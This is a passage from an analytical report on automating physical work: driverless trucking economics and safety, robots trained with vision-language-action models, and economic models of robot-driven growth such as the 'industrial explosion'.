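Highway fleets are still tiny. In February 2026 Aurora had 30 trucks, only 10 of them fully driverless, and had covered about 250,000 driverless miles (Jacobs 2026, *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*). Many of the others carried an observer because the truck maker required one. By late October Aurora had built just over 20 new trucks and expected to have 200 in operation by the end of the year (Land Line, *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*). That target looks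 tight, since the company expects to be building 20 trucks a week only in early December. It hopes to have 1,000 trucks by the end of 2027 and 30,000 by 2030. Two trucking companies, Charger and Hirschbach, have each agreed to take 500.

In China, Pony.ai has developed convoys in which a person drives the first truck and driverless trucks follow. In November 2025 it forecast that having one driver lead four driverless trucks would cut the cost per kilometre by 29%. Removing the driver from every truck would save more, but a convoy has someone present if a tyre bursts. Small, slow driverless vehicles have spread much faster in China than driverless trucks. One company, Neolix, had deployed over 10,000 driverless delivery vans by the end of 2025.

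American trucking rules are written for trucks with drivers. When a truck stops on the shoulder of a highway, federal law requires the driver to get out and set up warning triangles. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulator granted a five-year exemption that allows flashing beacons on the cab instead. An association of independent truckers and several safety groups objected. Another agency has proposed dropping the requirement for manual controls, such as turn-signal levers, in vehicles that only a computer will drive, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

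### How safe they are

In February 2026 Aurora reported a perfect safety record. American trucks with drivers are in an injury crash roughly once every three million miles, so they would be expected to have about 0.1 such crashes in Aurora's 250,000 miles. Aurora's record is therefore very weak evidence of whether its trucks are more or less safe than trucks with drivers. Serious errors have happened in testing. In April 2022 a truck from another developer, TuSimple, swerved into a concrete barrier in Arizona because its computer carried out an old steering command, and the person at the wheel couldn't prevent it.

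Waymo's driverless taxis have covered over a thousand times more miles. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in the same month, California barred them from its freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide while it investigated. It still operates on city streets.

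Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to November 19. That count doesn't adjust for distance, and Waymo drives far more than its competitors, so the count doesn't contradict the 82%.

The ban matters more to trucking than the crash count because freeways are where driverless trucks are expected to make money. Roadworks often disrupt normal driving there. Cones move overnight, lane markings contradict each other, and a worker's hand signals override both. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle one such situation badly. Because all its vehicles run the same software, any of them can make the same mistake, and a regulator may stop the whole fleet at once. A trucking company that relies on a single driving system could therefore lose all its capacity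 in an afternoon, whereas one with human drivers would still have most of them during a flu outbreak.

### What a driverless mile saves

Running a heavy truck in the United States cost a record $2.336 a mile in 2025, according to the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026). Driver wages ($0.818) and benefits ($0.210) made up $1.028 of this, or 44%. Fuel cost $0.482, and FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026) lists the smaller items.

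Removing the driver saves a trucking company less than $1.028 a mile, because the company has to pay for the driving system. Aurora aims to charge more than $0.85 a mile for its system, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). At $0.85, the trucking company would save 18 cents a mile, or about 8%.

Driverless trucks can also run for longer hours. An American truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, with a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving, and must then rest for 10 hours. A 1,000-mile trip that needs 15 hours of driving therefore takes one driver about 25.5 hours, while a driverless truck can do it in 15. Two drivers who take turns can nearly match that, but the company has to pay both.

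The average truck covered 85,991 miles in 2025, and Aurora's revenue targets imply more than twice that distance per truck each year. Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At $2 a mile for a full haulage service, each truck would have to drive 200,000 miles. Aurora's 2030 target of $5 billion from 30,000 trucks implies nearly the same distance at $0.85 a mile.

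A truck costs $0.283 a mile to buy or lease, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). If half of that cost depends on the truck's age and half on the distance it drives, spreading the age-related half over 200,000 miles a year instead of 85,991 would save 8 cents a mile.

| Case | Cost per mile | Change |
|---|---|---|
| With a driver | $2.34 | |
| Driving system at $0.85 a mile, 85,991 miles a year | $2.16 | −8% |
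| Driving system at $0.85 a mile, 200,000 miles a year | $2.08 | −11% |
| Driving system at $0.34 a mile, 200,000 miles a year | $1.57 | −33% |
| Driving system free, 200,000 miles a year | $1.23 | −47% |

The $0.34 comes from Aurora's goal of a 60% gross margin by 2030, which implies that providing the service would cost about 40% of the price. That row is closest to what the whole economy would save. Competition between developers would determine how much of that saving reaches trucking companies and their customers.

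Carriers that haul full trailers had average operating margins below 1% in 2025, so even an 8% cut in costs could multiply profit several times over for the first carrier to achieve it, until its rivals did the same. The gain from running trucks for longer hours is less certain because it depends on demand. In 2025, carriers left about 10% of their trucks without a driver because there was too little freight.

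Short routes may not save anything if they use transfer hubs. If the two handovers add $100 to each trip and the saving is 26 cents a mile (the third row of the table), a trip has to be about 385 miles long to break even. Dallas to Houston is only about 240 miles. The run from Fort Worth to Phoenix would save about $160 after paying for the handovers.

American tractor-trailers drive nearly 200 billion miles a year. If driverless trucks drove half of those miles and saved 77 cents a mile, as in the $0.34 case, the economy would save about $77 billion a year, or 0.25% of GDP. Aurora's 30,000 trucks would save about $4.6 billion a year, or 0.015% of GDP, close to what Amazon expects to save each year from its warehouse plan. Drivers account for only part of the 7.8% of GDP that American businesses spend on logistics, and their job includes more than highway driving.

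### The work at each end

On a long trip the driver also checks the brakes and tyres, secures the load, fuels the truck, signs for the cargo and waits. American enforcement officials designed an inspection scheme for driverless trucks in which trained staff check each truck before it leaves and every 24 hours on the road. Technicians have to drive out to breakdowns. These jobs take less labour than driving, but they require people spread along the route, which costs much more per truck for a company with 30 trucks than for one with 30,000.

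Waiting is the larger problem. A 2024 study by the same trucking institute estimated that drivers had to wait beyond the agreed time at 39% of their stops in 2023. If loading and unloading take four hours altogether, they account for 14% of the total time from Fort Worth to Phoenix with a driver and 21% without one. Between Dallas and Houston, a driver needs no overnight rest, so a driverless truck is no faster, and loading and unloading take about half of the total time either way.

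Carriers can reduce the time trucks wait at warehouses by leaving the trailer there and driving off with another. Truckload carriers already own three trailers for every truck, and a parked trailer costs much less than a parked truck with a driver in it. But the cargo still waits until someone empties the trailer.

Ports have already run into the same problem. Automated terminals can operate all night, but some operators told the American auditors that this wouldn't help, because truckers don't want to come at 3 a.m. and many warehouses are closed. The auditors, quoted by S&P Global, wrote that unless trucking and warehousing also speed up, any gains at the terminal "will be lost further down the chain".

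Driverless trucks would remove one of those obstacles because they can collect a container at any hour. They would give warehouses, too, more reason to open at night, and a warehouse with robots that unload trailers could do so with only a few staff. Each machine becomes more useful once the next one along the route works. Until then, a truck that arrives ten hours sooner may spend part of that time in a queue at the gate.

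## Robots that learn to handle objects

Most of the people still working in automated warehouses and factories do jobs that need dexterity, such as pulling items out of jumbled totes, packing boxes, and fitting wiring and carpets into cars. Engineers can't write rules for every crumpled bag or twisted cable, so they increasingly train robots from examples. Many of the most capable robots of this kind now run AI models trained on many tasks and types of robot. If only broadly trained models can do the remaining work, it isn't clear that narrow machines are enough.

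### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

A person first does the job by moving a set of controls while the robot's arms copy the movements. A computer records the movements together with the camera images. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the operator's next movements from the images.

A network trained only by imitation has two weaknesses. A small slip can leave a shirt in a position that no demonstration covers, which makes the next prediction worse and the next slip more likely. The robot also can't become much faster or more reliable than the person it imitates.

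A vision-language-action model starts with a network already trained on images and text from the web, so engineers don't need robot data to teach it what a cup looks like. Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, established this approach. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers told a robot running RT-2 to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. It moved the can to her photograph, although she wasn't in its robot training data.

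The start-up Physical Intelligence makes some of the best-documented models of this type. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, explain how one of them controls a pair of arms:

1. Three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist, photograph the scene. The model also receives the positions of the joints and an instruction, such as to make an espresso.
2. A vision-language network with about 4 billion parameters predicts the next step in words, for example picking up the coffee cup.
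3. A smaller network, with 860 million parameters, produces a short sequence of movements, with joint angles and gripper commands for every fiftieth of a second.
4. The arms carry out the sequence while the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Amin and colleagues then had the robot improve by practising:

1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. An operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
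2. A separate network learns to estimate, at any moment, how many steps remain before the robot finishes. Failed attempts count as extremely long ones.
3. Software uses the estimates to grade each movement. If the estimate falls from 100 steps to 80 while the robot takes only ten, the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule, and the movement counts as good. Human corrections always count as good.
4. Engineers retrain the model on all the attempts, good and bad, with the grades attached. In use, they set the grade to "good", so the model produces the kind of movement that earned it.

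Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and difficult laundry items the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the most varied laundry. In one run it made espresso for 13 hours.

A robot learned to assemble cardboard boxes in two rounds of practice, each with 960 attempts of up to ten minutes. Each round took at most 160 hours of robot time, or about a month of single shifts. The robot was slower after the first round than before it, and its output doubled only after the second.

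### Building for one task or training on many

Amazon's stowing robot combines learning with conventional engineering. Its software uses trained neural networks to estimate the space on a shelf, but engineers designed each type of movement, and the system can only stow items.

Hudson and colleagues compared stowing robots with people working on the same floor in March 2025. The robots stowed 224 items an hour and the people 243. Over 100,000 attempts, the robots put the item away properly 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3%, the robot abandoned the attempt with the item still safely in its gripper, which only wasted time. The remaining 4.8% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor. The robots succeeded in 91% of attempts to place an item in an open space, but in only 67% when they had to push other items aside first.

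The robots' defects matter more than their speed. One person feeds three robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, so the system appears to cut labour by 64% before counting the time spent fixing defects. The three robots produce about 38 defects an hour at that rate, and if each takes two minutes to fix, the labour saving falls to about 18%. People drop things too, so counting their mistakes would make the saving somewhat larger, but Hudson and colleagues reasonably want to concentrate on reducing defects before installing many more robots.

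Using a trained model instead of fixed rules to choose which item to put where raised the stowing rate by about 7%. But engineers have to keep collecting new data as the robot's movements change.

Physical Intelligence has instead moved towards one model for every task. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single model matched separately trained specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and sometimes worked faster. The specialists were still useful, because the single model learned partly from recordings of them at work.

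The same model folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data on them. It succeeded as often as human operators who were trying to fold with those arms for the first time and had an average of 375 hours of practice at controlling robots.

The robot did less well when asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and finished only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and engineers could then use those instructions to train it to do the job alone. They found only two recordings of a robot using an air fryer in the company's own training data, and in both the robot was closing it.

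### Paid work, trials and demonstrations

Some of these robots already do paid work. Ultra, a start-up that uses Physical Intelligence's models, packs real online orders in its customers' warehouses. Ultra reports, in an account published in February by Physical Intelligence (2026), that a robot packed for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote workers helping when it got stuck. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives the speed as 165 items an hour. If autonomy here means the share of time without help, each robot needs a person for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift, so one remote worker could cover at most 28 robots.

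Weave's laundry-folding robots at a San Francisco laundromat ran without help 92% of the time. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's general training, interventions per load fell by half. Both figures come from companies that sell robots, so they are not independent, but the robots were doing work that somebody needed done.

Humanoid robots have done less. Since 2024, the logistics company GXO has paid Agility Robotics for its Digit robots, which lift totes off wheeled robots and put them on conveyors in a warehouse near Atlanta. In November 2025 Agility announced that the Digits had moved 100,000 totes. That is fewer than 300 per working day, which one person could move in a couple of hours.

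A Figure 02 humanoid spent 11 months placing metal parts in welding fixtures at BMW's plant in South Carolina and contributed to more than 30,000 cars, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). The maker, Figure, reported about 1,250 hours of running time, or roughly seven months of one full-time job. A newer model arrived in June 2026 to sort parts into carts, a harder task because the parts come jumbled. Vedomosti describes most humanoid deployments as tests and notes that a specialised welding cell is cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders.

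The Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng uses 15 humanoid robots to load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98%, but a robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. The humanoids have handled 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours over a year. If those hours are the total for all 15, each robot has averaged only about 67 hours of work. ZhaoFeng uses humanoids because smaller factories often switch products, and a fixed arm can't easily adapt.

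Google DeepMind's latest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, has been controlling Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids in trials at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robots take loose parts from bins and arrange them in trays in the order the assembly line needs. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) gives a success rate of 96%. If each failure takes two minutes to fix, 100 parts still need eight minutes of human work, about half the time a person would need to sort them all at ten seconds each. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many.

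The published success rates are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Job | Setting | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowing at Amazon | Working warehouse | 85.9% | Attempts that put the item on the shelf with no drop, damage or other defect |
| Packing orders (Ultra) | Paying customer's warehouse | 96.4% | Work done without remote help |
| Loading bearing parts (ZhaoFeng) | Routine production | Over 98% | Parts loaded successfully |
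| Sorting car parts (Mercedes-Benz) | Trial on live production lines | 96% | Successful sorting, by Google's account |
| Making espresso (Physical Intelligence) | Company's own test | Over 90% | Drinks finished within 200 seconds with no serious mistake |
| Household chores (Figure) | Test in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | Whole tasks finished |

The stowing result is the second lowest in the table, but it is some of the strongest evidence. Human observers checked all 100,000 attempts, the robots were doing a real job, and the paper reports how fast people do the same work.

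Companies plan much larger deployments. GXO intends to install up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The German parts maker Schaeffler plans to have 1,000 to 2,000 humanoids by 2032, starting with box handling this month, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026). Tesla has started making its Optimus robot and may ship some to customers in 2027, according to Owens' *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026). For comparison, factories installed over 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025.

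The companies that make the models are at an earlier commercial stage. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence was in talks that would value it at about $20 billion, but it had no revenue (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

### The dispute over touch and data

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that today's humanoids are learning from the wrong data, because videos of people working don't record what their fingers feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment he describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, although she could see perfectly well. Brooks therefore expects that no amount of video will teach a robot to be dexterous. He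 expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's machines.

Brooks seems right that touch helps robots handle objects, but Physical Intelligence's results suggest he is probably wrong that they can do little without it. The robots that Amin and colleagues trained there had cameras and joint sensors but no sense of touch, and they still folded shirts and locked a coffee handle into an espresso machine. However, folding cloth tolerates small errors, and a success rate of 90% leaves plenty of room for touch to improve results. Hudson and colleagues concluded that stowing varied items needs both vision and force sensing, and Google has now added 5,000 hours of touch data to its training.

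Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, is more concerned about the quantity of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he argues that robots have far less to learn from than the text and images used to train chatbots. The 100,000 years comes from converting those words and images into time, according to the abstract of his talk at NYU. Xiaomi has one of the largest robot collections so far, with over 100,000 hours of real movements, judging by the title of a report that *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites. That is about 11 years, so Goldberg's figure is nearly 9,000 times larger.

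The three obvious ways to get more training data all have drawbacks. Simulators are inexpensive but often get friction and soft materials wrong, videos of people don't record forces, and remote operation produces only an hour of data for every hour of an operator's time. Goldberg prefers to use conventional engineering to build robots that are useful now and let them collect data as they work. If 10,000 such robots worked 20 hours a day, they would collect 100,000 years of data in 12 years. Much of that data would be repetitive, though, and a robot learns less from handling a million nearly identical parcels than from handling a million different objects.

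Other researchers expect scaling up to work best, as it did in language. They often cite the "Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods with more computing power repeatedly overtake methods that rely on human ingenuity. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence blame the slow progress of robotics on a lack of intelligence rather than on hardware. They believe one model can serve many robots and tasks.

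Some good evidence supports this view. Figure tested robots on tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them, and the robots completed 56% of the trials. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. The 100,000-year comparison may also overstate what robots need, because a vision-language-action model starts with what it has learned from the web.

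Nobody has shown how much more data it takes to make a robot reliable. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 0.1% means halving it between six and seven times. Practice roughly halved the failure rate in the hardest tasks that Amin and colleagues tried, and later halvings may be harder because the remaining failures are rarer and more varied.

Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, and Hausman and Springenberg's company makes general models. For now, the robots in paid use most resemble Goldberg's compromise. Even Ultra, which uses a general model, keeps its robots at fixed workstations, splits the work into small steps and has people ready to help. But general models have improved quickly since 2023, so it would be risky to assume that the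 engineered parts will stay necessary.

### A narrow job with a broad model

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting other companies adapt its models over the internet. Early users include the operator of a driverless wheel loader in Utah, according to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* lists others that pick strawberries, portion ingredients in commercial kitchens and help feed cows. The wheel loader scoops earth into a truck all day, a job as narrow as a welding robot's, even though the model behind it was trained on a wide range of work.

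So a robot's job can be narrow even when the model controlling it is not. That supports part of the claim that automation doesn't need general cognition. A robot that packs orders doesn't need to understand contracts or plan a holiday, and the models that control such robots are far from being able to do either, since one of them failed even with the air fryer.

But the evidence weakens another part of the claim. RethinkX's examples, chess engines and AlphaFold, each learned a single kind of problem, whereas robots that handle varied objects seem to benefit greatly from training on data unrelated to their job, including pictures from the web and other robots' movements. Amazon's stowing robot shows that a purpose-built system can still compete, but it took a large team and a lot of special hardware, and Amazon could spread the cost over 14 billion items a year.

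A shared model costs more to develop than a purpose-built system, but less to extend to each new task. As a hypothetical example, suppose a purpose-built system costs $10 million to develop, while a shared model costs $500 million plus $1 million to adapt it to each job. Automating ten jobs would cost $100 million with purpose-built systems and $510 million with the shared model. For a thousand jobs, the totals would be $10 billion and $1.5 billion. This is why a broad model matters most for the many small jobs that would never justify a machine of their own.

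To adapt the model, most customers still have to collect their own demonstrations, train the model on them, and collect more when the robot fails. Physical Intelligence says that construction, surgery and warehousing would each need an entire company. Robot.com, which is developing a custom model with Physical Intelligence, offers its wheeled humanoid for set roles such as packer and restaurant helper. Robot.com had placed nearly 40 of these robots with about a dozen customers by June, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026).

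These robots also still need general cognition. When Ultra's robot gets stuck, a remote worker looks at the screen and works out what has gone wrong. Better robots get stuck less often, but the cases that still reach the person are the strangest ones. Repair work consists largely of such cases, so a repair robot would need either a person on call or a general AI model to do the diagnosis, as well as better hands than any robot has today.

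### AI that helps to build the robots

General AI models can also make narrow robots cheaper without controlling them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon turns recordings from real cameras into thousands of simulated attempts at a task, and it examines video to help researchers find out why a robot failed. Infobae reports that robots can now learn new tasks in weeks instead of months. The start-up Almond used Physical Intelligence's service to train a robot to smooth the edges of metal spacers in four days of work.

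Ordinary robot programming is getting easier too. In a small 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked two teams of employees without robotics experience to make a robot dog fetch a ball. The team that could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished its tasks in about half the time. Today's models write code far better than those of 2025. Some researchers also want programs to play a larger part in controlling robots. *HarnessPAI* (2026) argues that a vision-language-action model needs a program to direct the work at a higher level.

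AI can cut only part of the cost of a standard factory cell. A complete system cost $126,000 in 2017, and about $83,000 of that went on everything except the arm. If half of the $83,000 paid for engineers' time and AI halved that time, the cell would cost about $21,000 less, the same saving as halving the price of the arm. AI can't replace the clamps and fences, and somebody still has to check that the finished cell doesn't crush the parts.

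Small production runs stand to gain more. If software and learned control cut the cost of setting up a job from $200,000 to $20,000, the setup cost for a run of 2,000 parts would fall from $100 to $10 a part. Ten dollars is still far too much for a simple bracket, but it might be worth paying for part of an aircraft engine.

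## When physical automation would speed up growth itself

Cheaper set-up would let factories use robots for many more jobs, but automating each job normally has only a level effect, meaning it raises output once without raising the long-run growth rate. If robots cut the cost of moving a parcel from $1 to 50 cents, the economy saves 50 cents per parcel from then on, but the saving doesn't grow each year.

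Two feedback loops could produce a growth effect instead. In the first, machines make more machines, so production can expand without more workers. In the second, automation speeds up invention, and the new inventions automate more of the work of inventing.

### Machines that make machines

The first loop is easiest to see when σ = 1. Output is then Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is the capital share.

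1. In growth rates, this becomes: output growth = TFP growth + α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth.
2. If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output does.
3. Putting output growth in place of capital growth gives (1 − α) × output growth = TFP growth + (1 − α) × labour growth.
4. Dividing by (1 − α) gives the long-run rate: output growth = TFP growth/(1 − α) + labour growth.

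With TFP growth of 1.2% a year and a constant workforce, output grows 1.8% a year if the capital share is 0.35 and 12% a year if it is 0.9. Higher output funds more machines, which raise output further, and this effect is far stronger when machines account for most of production.

Growth could take a very long time to reach 12%. Suppose automation raised the capital share from 0.35 to 0.9 overnight, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If people kept investing 20% of output, growth would start at about 2.9%, reach 4.1% after twenty years and 6% after fifty. If they invested half instead, growth would be about 12% from the start. Trammell and Korinek note that automation would raise the return on investment, but that people might save either more or less in response.

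If machines could do every task, the economy could keep growing without better technology. According to Trammell and Korinek, the key number is how many machines one machine can build in a year. Output grows exponentially if that number stays fixed, and growth accelerates if it rises. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

When σ is below 1 and people still do some essential tasks, the capital share, α, can't stay at 0.9. As machines multiply, spending shifts to the human tasks, so α falls towards zero and the multiplier 1/(1 − α) falls towards 1. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines can never do 5% of tasks. At σ = 0.3, making the other 95% free would raise output about 3.6-fold if nobody changed jobs. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5%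 a year. The loop would therefore cause a large rise in the level of output but no lasting increase in its growth rate.

Growth can speed up for decades without full automation if machines take over tasks more quickly. Trammell and Korinek show that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year sustains growth, provided capital is plentiful. At σ = 0.3, raising that fraction from 2% to 4% would add almost three points a year to growth, and after 35 years people would still be doing about a quarter of the tasks they do now. Each machine could be narrow, but engineers would have to automate tasks at twice the historical pace and keep it up.

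### What factories would need to reproduce themselves

Machines could also start the first loop without doing every job. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which machines take over only the production of capital goods, such as steel, factories and more robots. The stock of machines could then grow rapidly while people still did the nursing and teaching. But if consumer goods and services also need human labour and σ is below 1, those workers still limit how fast consumption, and so living standards, can grow.

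Reproducing factories takes a long chain of work. The table gives a rough judgment of how far specialised machines have got at each stage.

| Stage | What machines already do | What people mostly still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Haul ore without drivers at some large mines | Run diggers, repair trucks, clear roads |
| Refining | Run continuous processes under computer control | Reline furnaces, clear blockages, inspect pipes |
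| Parts | Cast, stamp and cut metal | Set up new jobs, change worn tools |
| Assembly | Weld, paint, place components on circuit boards | Fit cables, trim and other varied parts |
| Construction | Help with digging, lifting and surveying | Most building trades |
| Repair | Report some faults automatically | Find the cause, reach the part, replace it |
| Chips | Carry and process silicon wafers | Maintain the equipment, build new plants |

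Narrow machines do much of the work in mining, refining, parts-making and assembly. Repair is the most serious gap because every stage depends on it. Suppose an industry has a million robots, doubles the number each year, and needs one technician for every 20 robots. With a million technicians available, it could keep doubling for a little over four years, until it had 20 million robots. After that it could grow only as fast as it trained technicians. If better robots let each technician look after 200, the industry could keep doubling for another three years or so.

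Engineers could make repairs easier for narrow machines to do, much as the shipping container made cargo easier for cranes to load. A robot could swap a whole motor or sensor unit in a standard housing, and a specialised plant could repair or recycle the old one. People or general AI models would still have to diagnose unusual faults.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) divides the growth of a robot population into four stages. In the first, human-run factories make nearly all the robots. In the second, robots help with production, logistics and repair, but the human-run system still makes most new robots. In the third, production by robots sustains itself but eventually levels off. In the fourth, it becomes self-reinforcing and has no natural ceiling. The world is in the first stage, and factories are expected to install only about 7% more robots each year. Trammell and Korinek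 likewise report little evidence of self-reproducing growth in the supply chains for robots and computers.

This could eventually change even if robots don't become much cheaper. Trammell and Korinek show that if a machine can do all human work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. But their argument applies only if one machine, or a set of machines, can do all the work.

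### The industrial explosion

Several researchers think physical production could double every year or faster once machines do all the work, a scenario they call an industrial explosion. Binder makes the most detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses official 2017 tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. From these, he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if robots replaced workers.

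Binder finds that output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. This requires no new technology beyond the AI itself. The main change is that a robot economy could put nearly all its output into expansion, whereas people now consume about four fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have no one to run them. If the robot economy reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months. Robots and chips make up such a small part of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow growth.

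A cruder calculation gives a comparable but somewhat slower growth rate. In the example above, an economy growing at 1.8% a year has capital worth about three years of output. If it could reinvest all its output, its capital would grow by about 29% a year and double in around two and a half years. Binder's rate is probably faster because his robot economy doesn't need homes, shops and offices.

Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in two more. Mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals wouldn't matter much, but cheap oil would run out. With clean energy at today's costs, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

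MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect even faster growth, with doubling times measured in months. They suggest that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in under six months, and note that fruit flies reproduce much faster than factories could. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three phases. First, AI directs human workers, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Finally, machines that build things atom by atom double much faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times and how natural resources might limit growth.

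The payback times assume much better robots than today's. To repay $100,000 in six months, a robot working around the clock would have to do at least $23 worth of work an hour. Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks. If it worked three to ten times more slowly than a person, as robots typically do now, payback would take between four months and over a year. A robot could also pay for itself without having built another robot, let alone that robot's share of a steelworks, and the wages it saves would fall as robots became common.

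A yearly doubling would be extraordinary, but growth has sped up by larger factors before. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives doubling times of about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Those two speed-ups were about 250-fold and 67-fold, while going from 15 years to one would be 15-fold. However, two past transitions are too few to predict a third, and neither involved producing workers in factories.

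All these forecasts assume AI with general cognition, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. But his growth calculation would work just as well with a collection of narrow machines that together did all the necessary work. That work doesn't include every human job. As Binder points out, it doesn't matter whether machines can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

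Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. A 20-fold increase would match the rise in American income per person over the past 150 years, and would take less than five years if production doubled every year. If machines did only three quarters of the work, the same reasoning gives a fourfold gain. But not every former warehouse worker can become an electrician, and even if machines can copy themselves, someone still has to design the next ones. Binder expects AI to automate the final tasks before production reaches the limit, which is plausible for a general system but doesn't follow for a narrow one.

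### Work that growth can't do without

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) draws a similar but more formal distinction to Binder's between factory work and babysitting. Output can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, unless the price of that work rises without limit, while "supplementary" work can stay fixed as the rest of the economy grows. Bottlenecks may include energy, infrastructure, logistics and science, he suggests, while arts and crafts, hospitality and design may be supplementary.

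Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), and that compute keeps growing. He proves that machines then take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. From that point, output grows as fast as compute. This growth can be rapid and lasting, but it never becomes infinite. Wages stay above zero because a worker still saves the compute that a machine would need for the same job, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

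If Restrepo is right, narrow machines could leave many jobs unautomated and still raise the growth rate. But his bottlenecks include a lot of difficult physical work, such as maintaining infrastructure and providing food and shelter. He assumes that computers can control whatever machinery they need, and he counts energy as part of compute. The model therefore describes what happens after engineers have solved the problem of automating physical work.

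Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops that assumption. He lets some essential physical tasks need so much compute that machines can never do them. His growth formula is

output growth = (1 − β) × compute growth + β × (labour growth + growth in workers' productivity)

where β is the importance of physical work. In this version, workers keep a share β of all income permanently.

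Physical bottlenecks slow growth in Bara's model but don't stop it. If β is 0.5, compute grows by 20% a year, and neither the number of workers nor their productivity changes, output still grows by 10% a year. This is because he sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work, at exactly 1, so more cognitive work can keep raising output even when physical work is fixed. With σ below 1, growth would eventually fall to the growth rate of labour plus that of its productivity, which is zero in this example.

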